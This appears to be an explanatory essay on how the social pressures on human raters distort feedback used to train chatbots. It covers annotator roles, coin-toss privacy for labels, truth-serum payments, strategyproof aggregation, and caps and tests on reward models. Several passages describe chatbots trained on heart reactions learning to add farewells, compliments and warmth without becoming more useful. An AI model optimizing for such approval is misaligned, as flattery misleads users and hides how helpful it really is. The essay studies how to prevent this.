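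If watched and private raters make the same choices, a defender of the signaling view could say that the private raters imagined an audience, as Fridlund said of people who smile when alone. The researchers should therefore ask every rater how strongly she felt that someone would see her choices, and state in advance how much the groups must differ in this feeling for the test to be fair. If the watched raters felt far more exposed than the private ones and still made the same choices, an imagined audience would not explain the result.

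## Deciding what to correct and how to collect feedback

An experiment might show that 27% of raters choose a warm, vague reply in private and 65% choose it when a manager is watching. A developer would still have to decide which figure a chatbot should learn from. Private choices aren't always the better guide, and subtracting the audience's effect makes sense only when they are.

### The case for each answer

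Most people use chatbots in private. A writer who asks whether her story is ready to send out needs a helpful reply, and she doesn't benefit from a rater having looked kind in front of a manager. Private answers also seem to predict behavior better. In Braghieri's experiment, opinions students gave in private predicted their donations better than opinions given in public.

But private choices can be lazy or self-indulgent. The ChatGPT users who enjoyed flattery would presumably have enjoyed it just as much in secret. Someone who laughs alone at a cruel joke may still think a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't tell it, and answering in front of others makes her consider what she could defend. People have a similar dispute about elections. A 2016 draft of Ali and Bénabou's *Image Versus Information* points out that people generally regard the secret ballot as indispensable to democracy,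 but that Brennan and Pettit argued in 1990 that publicizing votes would bring them closer to the general interest.

Public answers are a good guide to people's standards only if people accept the standards they express. Fear of disapproval can sustain a norm after most people have stopped believing in it. In the published version of *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) give divorce and homosexuality as examples of conduct that went from heavily stigmatized to widely accepted, and warn that laws lag behind people's values where stigma is strong. A chatbot trained on public answers could also lag behind people's values.

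A developer can partly separate raters who accept a standard from those who only felt pressure by asking them a different question in private, such as "Which reply should a chatbot give to everyone who asks this?" If about 60% name the warm reply, many of the raters who chose it in public were probably applying a standard they hold. If only 30% do, the manager's presence probably explains most of the difference.

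### What the annotators are there to do

The right choice also depends on why the developer is asking for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under "extension", they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under "evidence", they provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, even if the designers disagree.

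The examples in this table are Coyne's, but the last column is an inference from each role, because Coyne doesn't discuss who should see the annotations.

| Role | Example | Answer to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The one that fits the company's guidelines, whatever the annotator privately likes |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | Whichever is right more often |
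| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | The private one, including private views about what others should accept |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | One given free of pressure from the developer |

Under extension, an annotator who drifts toward the answer her checker expects is doing her job. Coyne's example is the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, who wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They generally turned down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That year, an Anthropic team let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Filtering by agreement served OpenAI's purpose, but it would have damaged Anthropic's data.

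Annotators with authority are the hardest case. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and argues that selecting them for agreement with the designers, or overruling them, destroys the independence that gives their decisions force. The developer should therefore not watch them decide. It is less clear that they should be hidden from one another, since jurors deliberate face to face, though not in front of the judge.

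Many instructions don't specify whose standards annotators should apply. Coyne notes that annotators told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to follow company policy, their own standards or the community's. They may then guess what the person reading their work wants, which makes social signaling more likely. Coyne recommends annotating each quality separately, with a process designed for each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight each quality gets.

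Even a developer who has chosen the private answer should be careful about correcting public ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the "true" values that a correction tries to recover correspond to anything real. It also warns that corrections could remove valuable information or be used to get rid of inconvenient feedback. For example, a company could dismiss many complaints about its chatbot's treatment of a minority as attempts to look virtuous.

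This is a serious risk because the correction formula contains a number, λ, that the developer chooses or estimates. The developer can limit the risk by fixing the correction before seeing which conclusions it changes, applying it equally to praise and complaints, and keeping the original ratings. The developer should not use an estimate of λ from condolence letters to discount complaints about political bias. If the corrected and uncorrected data produce chatbots that behave differently on a sensitive topic, people outside the team should see both results.

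### Choosing how to ask

Asking raters to compare two replies instead of giving star ratings can reduce the need for correction, because any courtesy they extend equally to both replies cancels out. But comparisons can't show whether both replies are bad. A developer could use comparisons for training and collect a smaller set of private star ratings to check whether the chatbot's replies are good in absolute terms.

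Asking for feedback outside the chat window is easy, and would help if people soften ratings to spare the chatbot. However, the evidence that they do is weak, and a form that arrives later will get fewer answers, probably from unusually pleased or annoyed users. Users would also still have the company as an audience. For paid annotators, it probably matters more to keep their judgments of tone and taste from the person who decides on their next contract.

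Interviews can reveal why someone gave a rating, which may help distinguish kindness from real enthusiasm. The Mechanical Turk workers who gave chatbots high scores sounded less impressed when an automated interviewer questioned them. But people may also adjust their answers to suit an interviewer, and someone has to turn those answers into training data. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative and usable for training. In 2024 they thought open-ended comments were not usable enough, and suggested training a language model to convert them into ratings. Developers have since used experts' written comments to update reward models, which weakens that objection. But if the model that converts comments mistakes politeness for approval, its ratings will still reflect kindness rather than enthusiasm.

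### Training raters to follow a rule

Developers can also change how raters answer, so that the answers fit the formula used to interpret them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the path they preferred.

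People can sensibly choose between clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned during each clip, or they can judge the decisions by how far each move fell short of the best available one. A vehicle that grabs a coin while driving away from its destination does well by the first rule and badly by the second. A system that assumes people use one rule when they use the other will learn the wrong reward.

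Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people a rule for choosing between paths and had them practice it. For others, they changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They tested whether people's choices matched the intended rule more closely than a control group's, and whether a system that assumed the rule learned a better reward function from those choices.

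| Change | Intended rule | People per group | Choices fitted the rule better | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Points | 10 | Yes | No, it was worse |
| Training, same game | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
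| New question | Decisions | 9 | Not clearly | Yes |
| New question, game with random jumps | Expected outcome | 10 | Not clearly | Yes |
| New question, game with random jumps | Decisions | 10 | Not clearly | Mixed |

Training worked better than rewording, but it was tiring. People who had learned to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating in the new game, which may be why the training didn't carry over. In the game with random jumps, the reworded question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected outcome, but the only statistically clear shift was toward judging decisions. The groups were very small and the games were simple, so the results are better evidence that wording matters than that any particular wording will help.

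None of these experiments involved social motives. A stated rule might still reduce their effect by giving raters an excuse: someone told to choose the reply that gives the writer the better chance of publication can pick the blunt one without seeming unkind. But a rule also makes it clearer what the checker wants, and it replaces the raters' judgment with the developer's. Replacing their judgment suits extension and many factual questions, but it defeats the purpose if the raters are supposed to have authority.

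### Making effort visible and opinions private

Anonymity probably makes ratings more frank, but people often work harder when others can see what they do. Ali and Bénabou built a mathematical model of this trade-off. In it, a leader, such as a government or an employer, decides how visible people's contributions to a common project will be. People contribute more if they are generous, want to look generous, or think the project is valuable. The leader uses the average contribution to judge the project's value, then decides how much to invest.

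In the simplest version of the model,

average contribution = constant + θ + x × μ

where θ is the project's value, x is visibility and μ is how much people currently care about their image. Since μ is normally positive, greater visibility raises contributions. If the leader knew μ, she could subtract x × μ and recover θ exactly. If she doesn't, a high average might mean that the project is valuable or that people are unusually anxious to look good.

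If θ and μ are equally variable, the share of the variation in contributions that reflects the project's value is 1/(1 + x²), which is 100% when x = 0, 80% when x = 0.5, 50% when x = 1 and 20% when x = 2. Ali and Bénabou proved that the leader should choose some visibility, but less than she would if she could observe μ. Their 2016 draft gives the example of a sales team whose members can tell how well a product suits its customers. Publishing each person's sales makes them sell harder, but the firm may mistake their effort for a good product.

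People who rate AI contribute their time and attention. Anonymous raters may be franker and less careful. In the earlier example, careful raters with β = 2 chose the warm reply 27% of the time in private. If anonymity halved β to 1, they would choose it 38% of the time. The blunt reply would still rank first, but the developer would need about three and a half times as many ratings to be equally sure of that. Collecting more ratings from watched raters would not correct the ranking.

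Anonymity makes more sense when ratings are cheap to collect and careless errors are random. The errors may not be random, since a hurried rater might habitually pick the longer reply. Full anonymity also prevents a developer from noticing that all the bad ratings came from one person.

One compromise is to let managers see annotators' effort but not their opinions. A manager could see how many comparisons each annotator has finished and how she did on questions with known answers, but not which replies she preferred on matters of tone. If her work were stored under a code number instead of her name, the developer could still find and remove careless work. This arrangement works only if annotators believe that their opinions are kept private.

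### Hiding each answer behind a coin toss

Randomizing answers gives raters privacy without requiring them to trust the company. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In a version for AI feedback, an app on the rater's device flips each choice with probability 1/4 before sending it, so the company never learns whether a choice was flipped.

If p is the true share of raters who prefer reply A, the share recorded for A is

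¾ × p + ¼ × (1 − p) = ¼ + ½ × p

If 60% of the recorded choices are for A, the true share is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 70%. The company is much less sure about any one person. A recorded A raises the probability that she really prefers A from 70% to 87.5%, and a recorded B lowers it to about 44%, so anyone embarrassed by a recorded choice can plausibly attribute it to the app.

Randomizing the answers makes the estimate less precise. With n direct answers, the variance of the estimated share would be 0.7 × 0.3 / n, or 0.21/n. With n randomized answers, it is 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.5² × n), or 0.96/n. The developer therefore needs about 4.6 times as many labels for the same precision. With a thousand labels, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for direct answers and about 6 for randomized ones.

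Computer scientists measure this protection with a number called ε, which is smaller when privacy is stronger. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the link as

probability of a flip = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

so a flip probability of 1/4 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Later training can't weaken the guarantee, according to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), as long as it never uses the original labels.

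Training has to account for the flips. An ordinary reward model with β = 1 fitted to the recorded 60% would give a gap in value of 0.41, when the true 70% implies 0.85. Fitting ¼ + ½ × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) to the recorded choices, instead of the sigmoid alone, corrects this. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) analyzes how to estimate rewards from comparisons randomized in Warner's way, and proves that its method's error shrinks about as fast as that of any method with the same privacy could.

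In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy real language models lose when labels are flipped for privacy. They flipped about 27% of the labels (ε = 1) in Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons and trained the models with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The table shows how often each trained model favored the response that people had chosen, on comparisons held back from training.

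| Model | True labels | Flipped labels, ordinary training | Their corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

The corrected method randomizes the size and direction of each comparison's push on the model, so that the pushes are right on average. Jiang and colleagues start from the true labels, but the same pushes can be computed from labels that raters' devices have already flipped, by adding a fixed amount to each push toward the recorded choice. This matters because a rater who worries about the company seeing her true answer needs any flip to happen before the company receives it.

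Flipping labels also seems better than the usual way of making training private, which adds noise to every update of the model. On the same data, Jiang and colleagues found that noisy updates gave Qwen only 55% accuracy, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 16). Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, reached a similar conclusion with answers to the World Values Survey. But they flipped labels that already summarized many people's answers, so their method would not reassure an individual respondent. Their results at weak privacy settings are also little evidence of how much flipping harms accuracy, because at ε = 9 they expected less than one flip among 1,500 labels.

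In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) applied privacy protections only to the reward model, then used it to train the language model. On Anthropic's data, this worked better than earlier privacy-preserving methods.

Jiang's and Qi's teams used existing data, so they measured the drawbacks of privacy but not whether it makes people more candid. Raters may not understand the coin toss, or may dislike an app that sometimes reports the opposite of what they chose.

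Randomly flipping answers also protects people less when they answer many questions. Suppose an annotator picks the gentler reply 90% of the time and her colleagues do so 60% of the time. After flipping, the recorded rates are 70% and 55%. Over 500 comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so her manager could tell that she favors gentle replies more than her colleagues do, even without knowing her true answer to any one question. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that randomized answers become very inaccurate if they have to protect everything about a person who supplies many labels. Randomized answers therefore suit occasional users better than full-time annotators.

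### Paying for surprisingly common answers

For a question of taste, a developer can't reward honesty by checking answers against the truth. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this called Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment depends on

ln(share who gave your answer / average share that people predicted for it)

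and the rest on how accurate the predictions were. (The average is a geometric mean.) An answer therefore earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30% of raters say the blunt reply is better, but people had predicted that 20% would. Those who chose it score ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41. Those who chose the warm reply score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, although they are the majority.

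The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A rater who prefers the blunt reply expects that preference to be somewhat more common than a typical person would guess, so she expects to earn more by admitting it. Someone who prefers the warm reply has the same reason to say so. Giving the answer a rater thinks most people will give doesn't help, because people's predictions already account for its popularity.

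Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, honesty is the best strategy. The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and want to maximize their expected score. Raters with no settled opinion have nothing to reveal. If paid annotators, who answer similar questions for months, learn that blunt replies are usually chosen more often than annotators predict, they can earn more by always choosing blunt replies, whatever they think.

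Payment also has to outweigh the social motive. At ten cents a point, the difference between the two answers above is about five cents, which is too little to make someone defy a manager who controls their next contract. The method is therefore better as an addition to privacy than as a replacement for it.

### Raters who want to steer the system

Privacy doesn't stop people from misreporting to change what the system does, because they don't care who sees their ratings. Anonymity may even make them bolder. Their motives can be benign, as they perhaps were for the people who turned down unfair offers when they thought an AI was learning from them. Misreporting causes trouble when one person uses it to get their way at everyone else's expense.

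Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a reply from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, with an average of 5. The first person wants the result to be closer to 3, so she says 0 and brings the average down to 4. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether she says 0 or 3, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Chatbot replies have many qualities, which gives raters more ways to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about warmth. Reply A is worth ½ to each of them. Reply B is worth ¾ to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both are honest, the system picks A, which has the higher total value, 1. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she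 likes brevity. Reply A then appears to be worth 0 to her and ½ in total, so the system picks B. She gets ¾ instead of ½, but the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two recent methods for learning from raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case for one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating her view of a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

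They also proved that full protection can greatly reduce total value. With k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable total, or a tenth with ten raters, even with unlimited data. This is because, according to voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and in some cases both kinds of rule do badly for nearly everyone.

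Their alternative limits how much a rater can gain by misreporting, though it doesn't rule out such gains. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the data. The limit on a rater's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. With enough raters and enough data from each, the chosen behavior approaches the best one.

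The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can produce any combination of those features. Real chatbots can't always do that, since a reply can hardly be both very short and very thorough. Using the median also doesn't correct for courtesy, because if most raters choose warm replies because a manager is watching, the median rater does too.

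### Safeguards in training

Some social motive will remain however carefully a developer collects feedback, so the training method should limit the harm it does. The easiest step is to cap the weight on hearts and other reactions. The developer should put the different scores on a common scale before applying the cap. Otherwise, if predicted hearts vary five times as much as helpfulness scores, a weight of 0.1 on the unscaled hearts has the same influence as a weight of 0.5 on a common scale. The developer can also stop counting predicted hearts above a certain level, so that extra warmth adds nothing to the reward once a reply is friendly enough.

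A cap alone isn't enough. When Meta gave hearts a weight of only 0.1, the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled. A weighted sum always lets training give up some helpfulness if it gains enough hearts in return. A minimum helpfulness score rules out that exchange below a fixed point:

maximize predicted hearts, subject to helpfulness ≥ h

Both versions that Meta trained with hearts would have fallen below a minimum score of 1.50, which is just under the score of the version trained without them. The minimum should apply separately to each kind of conversation, because a good average can hide lower scores on, say, medical questions.

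The helpfulness minimum is only as reliable as the scores it is based on. If annotators knew they were being watched when they gave those scores, the scores may reward the same courtesy that heart reactions do. Better measures include whether the code ran, whether the facts were right, and what users say weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out.

Before training starts, the developer can test the reward model by adding a compliment or a farewell to several hundred replies, changing nothing else, and measuring how much the scores rise. The developer can then correct a factual error in the same replies and compare the increases. If the compliment raises scores more than the correction does, training will produce compliments.

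After training, the developer should compare the new version with the old one on randomly assigned conversations, measuring usefulness and counting farewells, compliments and exclamation marks. Changes in these counts are much easier to detect than changes in hearts. About 17,000 replies per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 1%. Detecting a 10% rise in hearts from Meta's rate of one per thousand replies would take about 1.6 million.

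More courtesy isn't necessarily a fault. Coyne argues that a company has a strong claim to decide its chatbot's style, and many users like a friendly one. But if farewells and compliments increase while usefulness stays the same, the developer should hold back the new version and find out which feedback caused the change. A company that wants a warmer chatbot can write that into its guidelines, where people can see the decision and object to it.
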